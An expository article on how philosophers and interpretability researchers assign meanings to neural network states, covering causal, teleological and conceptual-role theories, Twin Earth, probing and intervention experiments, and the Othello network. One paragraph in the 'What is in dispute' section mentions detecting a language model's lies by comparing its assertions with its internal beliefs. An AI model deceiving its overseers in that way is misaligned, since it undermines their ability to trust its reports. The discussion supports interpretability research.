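# Giving meanings to neural network states by their causal roles, and the states left uninterpreted

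## What it means to give an internal state a meaning

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through many simple units. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that take in text and continue it. An automatic training procedure sets the numbers inside such a network, so no programmer decides what any of them stands for. Researchers can copy out all these numbers and still not know whether a given pattern relates to Paris, a lie, or nothing.

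One way to give a pattern a meaning is to look at what causes it and what it causes. If pictures of cats reliably produce the pattern, and the pattern produces talk of cats, it is a good candidate for meaning *cat*. Philosophers developed this approach for human beliefs, and interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, now apply versions of it to language models. In his 1990 book *The Fragmentation of Reason*, the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that for all but a small part of the belief-like states a mind could have, this approach does not settle what would make them true.

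### One small network

Stich also helped build a network small enough to describe almost completely. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained it to sort sixteen sentences about animals into true ones, such as "Dogs have fur", and false ones, such as "Fish have legs". Its units form three rows, or *layers*, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The network receives each sentence as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" becomes 11000011 00001111.

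Every connection between two units has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly the first unit affects the second. To work out the value of a hidden unit, the program multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, adds one further number belonging to the unit (its *bias*), and squeezes the total into a fixed range:

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias and f the squeezing function. The output unit repeats the calculation on the four hidden values. A result near 1 counts as "true" and a result near 0 as "false". Training adjusted the weights and biases until every true sentence gave an output above 0.9 and every false one gave an output below 0.1. Every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, so there are 68 weights and five biases. These 73 numbers are all the network retains from its training,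 and they were enough to give the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

*Activations* are the values that the units take while the network processes a particular input. For "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently in hundredths). A different sentence produces different values, but the weights stay the same. The four values are the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional *activation space*. A *direction* in that space is a fixed proportion in which the coordinates change together, for example up on the first two units and down by the same amount on the other two. A single number measures how far a state lies along a direction. For the direction (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), the "Dogs have fur" state scores 0.5 × (21 + 75 − 73 − 12) = 5.5. Interpretability researchers look for directions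 that mean something, but this one was chosen arbitrarily and there is no reason to think it does.

Researchers look for directions because single units often fail to match single properties. Early work on image networks suggested that one unit might stand for *red* and another for *vertical edge*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that this matching broke down in larger networks, and that many researchers now suspect a network spreads each property over many units, as one of a great many directions nearly at right angles to each other. A *feature* is a unit or direction that a researcher treats as one candidate carrier of content. Large networks have room for many such directions. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) estimates that in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic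 released in 2024, the list corresponding to the four hidden values has over 10,000 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word).

### Content and truth conditions

An *internal state* of a network is either a pattern of activation or a stored setting of the weights. Its *content* is what it represents: an object, a property or a whole proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the example of Galileo's belief that the earth moves. The content of his belief is the proposition that the earth moves, and its *truth condition*, the way the world must be for the belief to be true, is that the earth moves. Galileo might have said "La terra si muove", but an English speaker who knows no Italian can believe the same thing.

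Networks can differ in the same way. Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the original sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from the first network's, yet both networks store the information that dogs have fur. Williams and colleagues borrow two terms from philosophy to describe this. The *vehicle* is the internal pattern, and the *content* is what the pattern represents. They complain, with some justification, that researchers use "feature" for both, so the word sometimes means a direction in activation space and sometimes the thing the direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

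An *interpretation function*, in Stich's term, is a rule that maps internal states to truth conditions. Stich's *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1991), a journal summary of two chapters of the book, gives the example of the belief he would express by saying "Thales drank water". Our intuitive rule maps one component of the belief to a certain ancient sage and another to H₂O, which makes the belief true if and only if that sage drank H₂O. We can write I(s) = p to mean that the function I assigns the truth condition p to the state s. The function may be undefined for some states, just as the square root is undefined for −9 among the real numbers.

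*Metasemantics* is the theory of what makes a state or word mean what it does, and so of what makes one interpretation function the right one. In Chalmers's example, it is a semantic fact that "+" means addition, and the metasemantic explanation might be how people use the sign. Philosophers usually call the subject psychosemantics when it concerns mental states. One kind of metasemantic theory is a *causal-functional theory*, on which a state's causal links to the world and roles in processing determine its content.

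The word "belief" is awkward here because its ordinary meaning already involves truth. In *The Value of Truth*, Loewer (1993) assumes, as he takes Stich to do, that a belief is a relation to a representation that has truth conditions. On that definition, every belief has truth conditions, so we can't ask whether some lack them. The looser term *belief-like state* therefore covers any internal state that stores information and guides inference and action as a belief does, whether or not it has a truth condition. Defining such states by their causal role has precedent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many cognitive scientists and philosophers are functionalists about belief, meaning that they distinguish it from hope, desire and other states by its typical causes and effects.

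Requiring a state to work "as a belief does" still rules out many states. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich separates beliefs from the states that merely help to produce them by two marks, access to consciousness and inferential integration. Integration means, roughly, that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to yield new ones. Whether a network has anything like consciousness is too contested for the first mark to be of much use, but a researcher can look for integration. A state that registers an edge in an image and feeds only the next step of image processing lacks it. Nothing in the sixteen-sentence network, one of those that Ramsey and colleagues themselves call "tiny toys", really has it either, because the stored information leads only to one output number.

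### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Suppose a researcher finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a language model at the same moment. Chalmers points out that the system could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. It could also be representing the statement that humans kill. A *proposition*, such as *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*, is true or false, while a *concept*, such as *cat* or *Golden Gate Bridge*, is neither by itself. The researcher cannot tell from a list of active concepts which proposition, if any, the system has formed from them.

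Giving a state a meaning also requires knowing the system's attitude towards the proposition. A *propositional attitude* is a stance such as believing a proposition, desiring it, intending to bring it about, or supposing it for the sake of argument. A system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, though the proposition may be the same. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief is supposed to conform to the world, whereas the world is supposed to conform to a desire. A desire therefore has a satisfaction condition instead of a truth condition. It still needs a content, so if a theory leaves some beliefs uninterpreted, there is reason to expect that it will leave some goals uninterpreted too.

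An internal state can have a meaning even if the system has no mind. Chalmers gives the example of a thermostat in a cold room that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He counts both states as *generalized* propositional attitudes, a category he introduces partly so that interpretability researchers can study a network's goals and its model of the world without first settling whether the network thinks. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. His sample log explains a chess program's move by its goals and judgments, and wouldn't explain the move without them. The program has the goal of winning and judges, with probability 0.8, that moving its queen to f8 will win. It then adopts that move as a goal and makes it.

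### Occurrent and stored attitudes

People still believe that Paris is the capital of France when they are asleep. Philosophers call such an attitude *dispositional* or *stored*, and call one that is currently active *occurrent*. Chalmers places a neural network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its stored attitudes in its weights.

The mapping is convenient, but its account of stored beliefs has been disputed since at least 1990. Some critics suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that the belief that dogs have fur might be the activation pattern 21, 75, 73, 12. They replied that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even if they haven't thought about it today, while a network has at most one activation pattern at a time and loses it when the input changes. The critics then proposed that the stored belief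 is the network's standing disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues objected that this disposition, though it lasts, cannot be separated from the network's other dispositions. In ordinary psychology, Inspector Clouseau may believe both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs, and conclude from only one of these beliefs that the butler is lying. In their network, many of the same weights take part in every answer, so it seems to make no sense to ask which stored belief produced a given answer.

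They concluded from this that if human memory works like their network, beliefs as common sense understands them do not exist. They conceded that the network might contain separate encodings that nobody had yet discovered, and that finding them would seriously undermine their argument. At the time, they could fairly reply that it was up to critics to show that these encodings existed. That reply is weaker now that researchers can look for them by decoding information from activations and then altering the activations to see what changes.

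Stored attitudes are also hard to count. Anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*, which would make the list of beliefs infinite. Chalmers suggests that a log might include only occurrent attitudes for this reason. A claim about what share of a model's beliefs researchers have interpreted is therefore hard to assess without knowing which attitudes were counted.

### Why a state may be uninterpreted

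*Uninterpreted states* are belief-like states to which a given method assigns no content. They all appear in a researcher's records as a blank next to a feature, but the blank can have three quite different causes.

The state may be *unread*, meaning that it has a content people could put into words, but nobody has found it yet. The hidden encodings that Ramsey and colleagues allowed for would be unread states, and more work or better tools would reveal their content.

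An uninterpreted state may have a content that is *inexpressible* in our terms because we lack the concepts to state it. Stich's *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies* (1991) has an example that shows how this could happen, though he uses it to criticise a notion of truth that applies only to thoughts a person can already frame. A scientist believes that hydrogen has a valence of +1. A schoolboy without the concept of valence cannot say what would make that belief true, but it still has a truth condition, which he could come to grasp by studying chemistry. People interpreting a network would be in the boy's position, but they might have no textbook to teach them the missing concepts. Chalmers allows for propositions that neither our language nor the system's own can express. He thinks that recording them may require new notation, which might capture them only imperfectly.

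Or the state may be *without content*. Stich holds that if the elements of a mental representation lack the right causal connections to the world, or combine in ways too unlike ours, our intuitive interpretation function gives the representation no truth condition. It is then neither true nor false, and further study won't uncover a meaning. Stich still thinks that a mind built from such states could serve its owner extremely well.

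If researchers study a feature for years without finding a meaning, they cannot tell from that failure alone whether they used the wrong tool, lack the concept, or there is nothing to find. Whether a state is left uninterpreted also depends on the method as much as on the state, since a theory that bases content on behaviour may assign a meaning where a theory based on causal links to the world assigns none.

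### What is in dispute

The most basic disagreement is over whether a state's causal role (what causes it and what it causes) is enough to give it a meaning, and a single meaning rather than several.

People also disagree about how many states causal role leaves uninterpreted. Stich's claim is about all possible minds, most of which will never exist. The number of features that researchers have not yet interpreted in a particular language model depends on that model and the current state of research on it, so it can't prove or disprove his claim, whether it is large or small.

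The uninterpreted states may also matter for safety. Chalmers considers it crucial for safety to know an AI system's goals and its model of the world, and Williams and colleagues note that lying, on the usual definition, requires that the speaker not believe what they say. Detecting a lie from a model's internal states would therefore mean comparing what the model asserts with what it believes. If the states behind its behaviour have no truth conditions, there is no belief to compare. Engineers can still monitor the causes and effects of those states without knowing what, if anything, the states mean.

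## The causal-functional view: meaning from causes and effects

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. The interpreter must use the physical facts to "solve for the rest", as Lewis put it. Chalmers recounts that Lewis also proposed a format for the answers, in which Karl believes (or desires), to a certain degree and at a certain time, the proposition that a given sentence expresses. The project's name, *radical interpretation*, came from Donald Davidson, whose interpreter worked only from behaviour.

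Nobody knows enough about any person's brain to attempt Lewis's task, but Chalmers points out that researchers have much better access to the facts about a neural network. In his computational version of the problem, the interpreter starts with the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, adds the relevant facts about its surroundings, and solves for the network's propositional attitudes. Researchers can obtain nearly all of this information. A few facts may stay out of reach, because no algorithm can work out for every program whether it will ever stop running, and an attitude might conceivably depend on that. The main thing missing is a rule that leads from the computational facts to the attitudes, which causal-functional theories try to supply.

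If a pattern of activation is about Thales and not Socrates, something must make it so. The pattern doesn't resemble Thales, and nobody stipulated that it should stand for him, so its causes and effects are a sensible place to look. Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, compares the problem with one in genetics. If a woman has one son with haemophilia and one without, biologists look for a chemical difference between the two egg cells. They don't accept "has the gene for haemophilia" as a fact that needs no further explanation. Field thinks that facts about meaning need explaining too, and a causal connection to Thales is the kind of fact that could explain why a state is about him.

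### From "Thales drank water" to a truth condition

Stich assumes that the belief he would express by saying "Thales drank water" is a particular brain state made of components, conventionally written in capitals as THALES, DRANK and WATER. A given network may not have separable components like these, and the sixteen-sentence network apparently did not. The view then needs an account of what each component refers to and how the references combine.

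Field takes the first account from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People who knew Thales used a name for him, others picked it up from them, and a long chain of such borrowings connects him to anyone who thinks about him today. The chain for WATER is shorter, since people drink H₂O and wash in it. Sometimes the chain runs through experts, as when laypeople pick up the word "muon" from physicists, whose experiments bring them into causal contact with muons.

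In Bertrand Russell's older theory, a name refers to whoever fits a description that its user associates with it. Someone might associate "Cicero" with "the man who denounced Catiline." Historians could discover that Cicero never denounced Catiline, but Russell's theory would make that discovery impossible. If a causal chain connects a name to its bearer instead, someone can be wrong about nearly everything Thales did and still be referring to him.

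The second account comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who in the 1930s showed how to define truth for whole sentences from the references of their parts. Field's version of the definition covers names and one-place predicates such as "is sick", but it extends easily to a relation such as "drank". The derivation goes as follows:

1. THALES denotes a certain ancient sage.
2. WATER denotes H₂O.
3. DRANK applies to a pair (x, y) if and only if x drank some of y.
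4. A thought made of a name, a relation and another name is true if and only if the relation applies to the pair of things that the names denote.
5. So THALES DRANK WATER is true if and only if that sage drank some H₂O.

More complicated thoughts need further clauses. NOT-A is true if and only if A is not true. A AND B is true if and only if A is true and B is true. For a thought about everything, Field treats the variable x as a temporary name, so the thought FOR ALL x, A is true if and only if A is true whatever object x names. The definition is *recursive*, meaning that each clause reduces the truth of a longer thought to the truth of shorter ones until only names and predicates are left. "Thales drank water and Thales did not drink wine" is therefore true if and only if Thales drank H₂O and did not drink wine. With a few dozen components and these clauses, an interpreter could give truth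 conditions to an unlimited number of thoughts.

Steps 1 to 3 still use the words "denotes" and "applies to", which need explaining as much as "true" does. Tarski replaced them with what is in effect a list: "Deutschland" denotes Germany, "Frankreich" denotes France, and so on. Field objects that a list explains nothing. If it did, he remarks, one could reconcile witchcraft with physics by listing every witch and her victims. He compares denotation to the valence of a chemical element, a number that governs how the element combines with others. A nineteenth-century chemist could have defined valence by listing +1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur, and so on for every element. Every entry would have been correct, but chemists only learned why potassium has its valence in the early twentieth century, when they traced valence to the structure of atoms.

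Causal chains are meant to explain denotation the way atomic structure explained valence, but they don't yet, because nobody has described precisely which chains count. Field doubts that anyone, Kripke included, expects a purely causal theory of denotation to succeed. He regards causal chains as one factor in denotation, but thinks they give new hope of explaining how words connect to things.

### How a symbol comes to mean "and"

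No causal chain leads from AND to some object in the world, so its meaning has to come from its role in reasoning. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, shows how this could work for "if … then". Suppose a system has stored FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL, and we don't know what the arrow means. When the system also stores FELIX IS A CAT, it tends to add FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. If it stores FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to add FELIX IS NOT A CAT and to keep FELIX IS A CAT out. If it has to settle whether Felix is an animal, it tends to start looking for FELIX IS A CAT. Because the arrow has these effects, it expresses "if … then".

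The same method works for "and". Suppose a system uses an unknown symbol #. It tends to produce P # Q whenever it has stored both P and Q, and to produce both P and Q whenever it has stored P # Q. Suppose too that these steps never lead from truth to falsehood. Then P # Q must be false if either P or Q is false, because it leads to both of them, and true if both are true, because together they lead to it. So # has the same truth table as "and". If the system instead went from P alone to P # Q, but not from P # Q to P, "or" would be the better reading.

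The argument assumes that the steps preserve truth, but real reasoners make mistakes. Block leaves open whether the role that fixes a symbol's meaning is its role in people's actual reasoning, including common fallacies, or the role it would have if they reasoned well. Some idealisation seems unavoidable, because if every mistake counted towards a symbol's meaning, hardly any symbol in anyone's head would mean "and".

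The derivation has used components with causal connections to the world and ways of combining them that Tarski's clauses cover. These match the two requirements that Stich finds in our intuitive interpretation function, and he holds that many possible systems of mental storage would fail to meet at least one of them.

### Theories of information and theories of use

Chalmers groups the main theories by two conditions. Under the *information condition*, a state represents whatever it correlates with in the relevant circumstances, so an interpreter looks at what causes the state. Under the *use condition*, a state represents X if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X, so the interpreter looks at the state's effects.

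Fred Dretske worked out the best-known informational theory in 1981. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give his definition: a state s carries the information that p if and only if, given certain background conditions,

P(p | s) = 1

On a strict definition, a state s carries the information that p when p is certain once s has occurred. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire, at least where nothing else makes smoke. Because few states in a brain or a network make anything certain, other theorists require only that s raise the probability of p.

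Jerry Fodor's causal theory tries to explain how a symbol can have causes that it does not represent. On a simple causal theory, a symbol represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a blow to the head might cause someone to think DOG, though DOG does not mean *blow to the head*. Fodor's answer is *asymmetric dependence*. A fox at dusk may trigger DOG, but only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering DOG, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still trigger it even if foxes never did. The blow to the head fits this pattern less well, since it might trigger DOG whether or not dogs ever had. Fodor also required that a representation have its own effects on the system's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this matters for neural networks because a powerful enough probe could extract information from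 a network's activations that the network never uses.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed *teleological* theories, which add biological purpose. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, defines purpose by history, so that A has the purpose of doing B just in case A is there now because some past process selected things that do B. A desire's satisfaction condition is then the result it has the purpose of producing, and a belief's truth condition is the condition it has the purpose of occurring with. The selection need not be genetic. A pigeon that has learned to press a bar for food presses it *in order to* get food, although none of its ancestors ever saw a bar. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a language model is also the right kind of selection process, but they acknowledge that the first and longest phase of training rewards the model for predicting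 text, not directly for representing the world or telling the truth.

Block's own theory is a *conceptual-role* theory, on which part of a symbol's meaning is its role in reasoning and decision-making. This role includes only the causes and effects of the symbol that contribute to inference, decision and the like. Block compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the causes and effects that bear on human dining and so excludes, for example, any amusement a herring gives a penguin.

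Block admits that he cannot say when two symbols have the same role. If one person infers DANGEROUS from TIGER and another does not, it is unclear whether they mean different things by TIGER. The same problem arises if they differ over whether to infer ANIMAL. Block suggests measuring how similar two meanings are along many dimensions instead of classing them as the same or different. That may be right, but truth conditions do not come in degrees, so a theory of this kind still needs something else to settle what TIGER refers to.

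*Success semantics* goes back to a 1927 remark by Frank Ramsey, and Jamie Whyte defended a version of it in 1990. In Papineau's formulation, the truth condition of a belief is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. Suppose Anna wants chocolate, believes that the new shop sells it, and goes there. Her trip will get her chocolate if the shop sells it, so her belief is true if and only if the shop sells chocolate.

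Papineau has answers to most of the obvious objections to this. Anna's trip also depends on her belief that the shop is round the corner, so the truth of any one belief doesn't guarantee success. Papineau proposes to solve for the truth conditions of all her beliefs together, like a set of simultaneous equations. She might get her chocolate by luck, from a stranger in the street, but a truth condition has to guarantee success every time anyone acts on a belief of that type. Nobody will ever act on most beliefs about the distant past, but the definition concerns what would happen if someone did.

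A harder problem is that the definition relies on the idea of a desire being satisfied, which needs explaining as much as truth does. Papineau says that defining satisfaction in turn as what true beliefs lead to would be like solving one equation with two unknowns. He instead uses the biological purposes of desires to fix their satisfaction conditions, and then uses success to fix the truth conditions of beliefs.

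### False beliefs and plastic ice-cream

Any theory of content has to allow for error, but causal theories at first seem not to. A real ice-cream can cause the belief that there is an ice-cream in front of you, but so can a plastic one or a hologram. If the belief represents whatever causes it, it represents *a real ice-cream or a plastic one or a hologram*, and so it can never be false. Papineau calls this problem "disjunctivitis". Dretske's definition of information similarly rules out error, because a state cannot carry the information that p unless p is the case.

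Dretske's remedy is to separate what a state represents from the information it carries at a given moment. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the state represents p if it carried the information that p at the end of a learning period. After that, it can occur without p and be mistaken. But this seems to require that nothing could have fooled the learner during the learning period. If a child would have mistaken a plastic ice-cream for a real one even then, the probability of a real one given the child's state was less than 1, so the state didn't carry the information that one was there. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, concludes that neither theory achieves what its author hoped for.

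The teleological view handles plastic ice-cream better, because a thing can have a purpose and fail to fulfil it. People can form beliefs about ice-cream because of real ice-creams, not plastic ones. In a well-known counterexample, natural selection may have disposed people to believe before a fight that they won't get hurt, even when they probably will, because the belief stops them from flinching. On this view, the belief would have the purpose of occurring when it is false, and its truth condition would include cases in which the fighter gets hurt.

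Papineau replies by distinguishing two purposes that a belief can serve. The normal purpose is to guide action so that it satisfies desires, and only this purpose fixes the belief's truth conditions. Keeping a fighter from flinching is a special purpose, which overrides his desires for the sake of his genes. Cuthbert Coward, for example, would rather stay unhurt than win. If someone persuades him that he is safe, and he joins the battle and gets wounded, the belief may have served its special purpose, but it had to be true for Cuthbert to get what he wanted.

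The reply works for Cuthbert because it is clear what he wants. To apply it to a language model, we would first have to find desires for the model's beliefs to serve. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have internal representations of the world, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for the models to count as having desires. Until that is settled, Papineau's way of separating true beliefs from merely useful ones is hard to apply to language models.

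### Which link in the chain?

When someone sees a glass of water, light travels from the glass to the eye, the retina responds, signals pass along nerves, and WATER becomes active. The water and the pattern on the retina are both among the causes of WATER, so the view has to explain why WATER represents the water and not the pattern. The information condition tends to favour the pattern. A hologram of a glass of water could produce the same pattern with no water present, so WATER correlates better with the pattern than with the water.

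A belief's effects help identify which of its causes it is about. Someone who is thirsty and reaches for a glass will get a drink if there is water in it, whatever the pattern on the retina. The attempt fails if the glass is a hologram, even though the retinal pattern is right, and succeeds in odd lighting, even though the pattern is unusual. Because the presence of water guarantees success, success semantics correctly implies that the belief is about the water, not the retinal pattern. So does a teleological theory that ties the purpose of beliefs to success in action.

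This is less help with Thales, since hardly any action now depends on what he drank. The causal chain runs back from the thinker through books and teachers to the first people who used the name, then to Thales himself, and beyond him to his parents. Replying that the chain stops at the person the first users named would be circular, because naming is one of the things the theory has to explain. A more promising reply is that the first users had practical dealings with Thales, that the success of those dealings depended on facts about him and not about his parents, and that later users inherit the reference from them. Nobody has turned this reply into an exact rule.

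The problem also affects language models, because the causal chain from water to a text-only model runs through people who wrote about water. The model's internal state might represent the liquid or only the word "water". Muons give some support to the first reading, because most people can think about muons even though their only connection to them is through other people's words.

### Twin Earth

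The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Everyone on Earth has a duplicate there whose brain is in the same state, apart from the water in it. But the causal chain behind the duplicate's WATER leads back to XYZ, so it denotes XYZ. Two people in the same brain state can therefore have beliefs with different truth conditions. The view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings is called *externalism*. Tyler Burge argued that content can also depend on social surroundings, such as how experts use the word "arthritis".

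This looks awkward for a theory meant to explain behaviour. Block imagines that his trousers are on fire while he stands beside a swimming pool. He believes that water puts out fires, so he jumps in. His duplicate on Twin Earth jumps into a pool of XYZ. Surely the explanation is the same in both cases, even though Block's belief is about H₂O and his duplicate's is about XYZ.

Block's solution is a *two-factor theory*. One factor is *narrow content*, which consists of conceptual role, lies entirely inside the head, and explains why both men jump. The other is *wide content*, which includes what the belief refers to and settles whether it is true. The two factors are connected, because narrow content determines what a state would refer to in each environment. In the notation of interpretation functions, I needs a second argument for the environment. If s is the state THALES DRANK WATER, then:

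I(s, Earth) = *that sage drank H₂O*

I(s, Twin Earth) = *that sage's duplicate drank XYZ*

The state s is the same in both lines, and the difference in truth condition comes from the environment. (Stich uses XYZ for another purpose, to show that a different interpretation function could map WATER to *H₂O or XYZ* even on Earth.)

Block also argues from scientific practice. Suppose a tour bus carries equal numbers of people from Earth and Twin Earth, with no relevant differences in their genes or in anything that has ever affected their senses. The Earth passengers prefer drinking water to drinking petrol. The Twin Earth passengers have no attitudes to water, because none of their words or thoughts has ever referred to it. A psychologist who counted this as a psychological difference would have to attribute it to a factor that makes no difference to anyone's body. Block concludes that psychology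 needs a way of classifying beliefs on which all the passengers are alike.

Gilbert Harman prefers a single factor. His conceptual roles extend outside the head to the objects that people see and handle, so part of what makes a concept the concept *red* is its involvement in perceiving red things. Block calls these roles "long-armed" and suspects that the disagreement is only verbal, because the part of Harman's roles inside the skin is narrow content and the part outside covers what a theory of reference would cover. Fodor had the opposite worry, that nothing worth calling meaning is left once you subtract the world. Block doesn't mind if people call narrow content a mere determinant of meaning. It isn't a truth condition by itself, since it yields one only together with an environment.

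Papineau thinks a teleological theorist should find none of this surprising. If content depends on what past selection favoured, it depends on more than the present state of the brain. Similarly, a complete copy of a neural network's weights and activations might not be enough to determine what its states represent. Engineers on Earth and Twin Earth could train identical networks on identical text, and one network would end up with states about H₂O and the other with states about XYZ. Chalmers therefore includes the network's environment and history among the things an interpreter has to know.

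### Why information and use have to work together

According to Chalmers, it is widely believed that neither the information condition nor the use condition can provide a complete theory. The information condition works well for perception. Cells in the visual system that fire at edges of a certain orientation plausibly represent such edges, because their firing correlates strongly with them and did so while the visual system was evolving. The condition works less well for abstract concepts such as *addition* and *democracy*. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 is certain whatever else happens, so P(2 + 2 = 4 | s) = 1 for every state s. Under Dretske's definition, smoke and every state of every network would therefore carry the information that 2 + 2 = 4.

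Use works better for addition. If a state takes in representations of two numbers and reliably leads to a representation of their sum, its role is good evidence that it represents addition, just as the role of # was good evidence that it meant "and". But Chalmers notes that use often leaves the content indeterminate. In the case of success semantics, Papineau points out that if we systematically swap what names and predicates refer to, in both beliefs and desires, acting on true beliefs still satisfies desires. Something other than success, such as a causal link or a biological purpose, has to rule out the swapped interpretation.

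Combining the two conditions has therefore become common. In Chalmers's theory, something like information is central to perception, and inferential role is central to thought. A combined theory still needs a rule for cases where the two conditions assign different contents. Suppose a unit in a network responds only to pictures of cats, but raising its activation makes the network produce text about dogs. A theory that requires both conditions to agree leaves the unit uninterpreted, while one that accepts either condition gives it two contents.

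## The mechanistic view: meaning tested by decoding and intervention

Researchers can test whether a network contains a unit that responds to cats but produces output about dogs. They can record what each unit responds to, change its activation, and rerun the network on the same input. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, relies on this access. It suggests a practical version of the causal-functional view, on which to say that a state means *cat* is to predict what researchers will find when they decode the state and when they alter it.

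Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three such predictions. A set of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept conditions like these, and Harding treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a definition. Her contribution is to describe an experiment for each condition.

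### Reading a state with a probe

Researchers test whether a network's activations carry information about a property by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a translation network whose first hidden layer might carry information about whether the input is English or French. A researcher runs many sentences through the network, records the layer's activations, and labels each record with the correct language. The researcher then trains the probe on some of the records and tests it on the rest. The simplest kind, a *linear* probe, has one direction in activation space for each possible answer. It scores each answer by how far the state lies along that answer's direction, and picks the answer with the highest score.

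Harding measures information as a reduction in uncertainty:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h is the activations, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before the activations are known, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty after. If half the sentences are French, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's average error in bits cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so an error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the language. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a better probe might have succeeded.

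A probe can also mislead if it is more complex than the network's later layers, because it may work out something that they could not. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where clues that a clever person can follow may be too hard for you, but you can surely follow any that a child can. Researchers therefore prefer small, linear probes, and often train the same probe on a network with random weights as a control.

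Even a good probe shows only that a network's state contains some information, not that the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. To test whether a network uses the information, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the output changes.

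### Changing the probed state

Harding's test of whether a network uses information about a property is to remove that information from an activation, leave the rest of the activation alone, and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Removing the information is hard because nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract it, so she requires a drop in the information extracted by every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. It is also hard to leave the rest alone, because the same activations usually carry information about several properties at once.

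Her example of the second problem is the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", in which the language model BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If a researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular and this difference disappears, BERT may have been using that information, or the difference may have disappeared because the change also scrambled the information about sentence structure that BERT needs to identify "man" as the subject. Harding proposes a control condition that requires probes for every other property to give nearly the same results before and after the change. She acknowledges that real experiments can only approximate this, since nobody can list every other property.

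To test for misrepresentation, a researcher repairs a state instead of damaging it. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and the researcher suspects that it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. She pushes the state towards *noun*, again leaving the rest alone. If BERT now accepts the sentence, the suspicion was probably right. This helps somewhat with Papineau's "disjunctivitis", the problem that one could always say the state meant *verb or noun that looks like a verb* and so was correct all along. If the state meant that, it would no longer explain why BERT got the sentence wrong.

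A state may have a causal role even if intervening on it has no effect. Yetman points out that a grease fire and a lightning strike may both burn down a house at the same time, so that preventing only one would not have saved it. Neural networks often contain this kind of redundancy, but researchers can rerun a network as often as they like, disabling each suspected cause separately and then both together.

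### The Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both kinds of test to a network that continues lists of moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, and whether the next move is legal depends on the board position after all the changes so far.

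The network had eight layers with activations of 512 numbers each, and it trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, as 60 arbitrary "words". The data did not include the rules, a picture of the board, or any indication that square C4 is next to B4. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games of every kind was 0.02%.

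*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a crow that sits outside your window and hears the moves of many board games you play, without seeing the board. It starts calling out moves that are nearly always legal. You then find that it has laid out two sorts of seed in a grid that exactly matches your current game. The grid would be evidence that the crow has information about the board. To test whether the crow uses the grid to choose its calls, you could replace one seed with the other sort and listen for a change in them.

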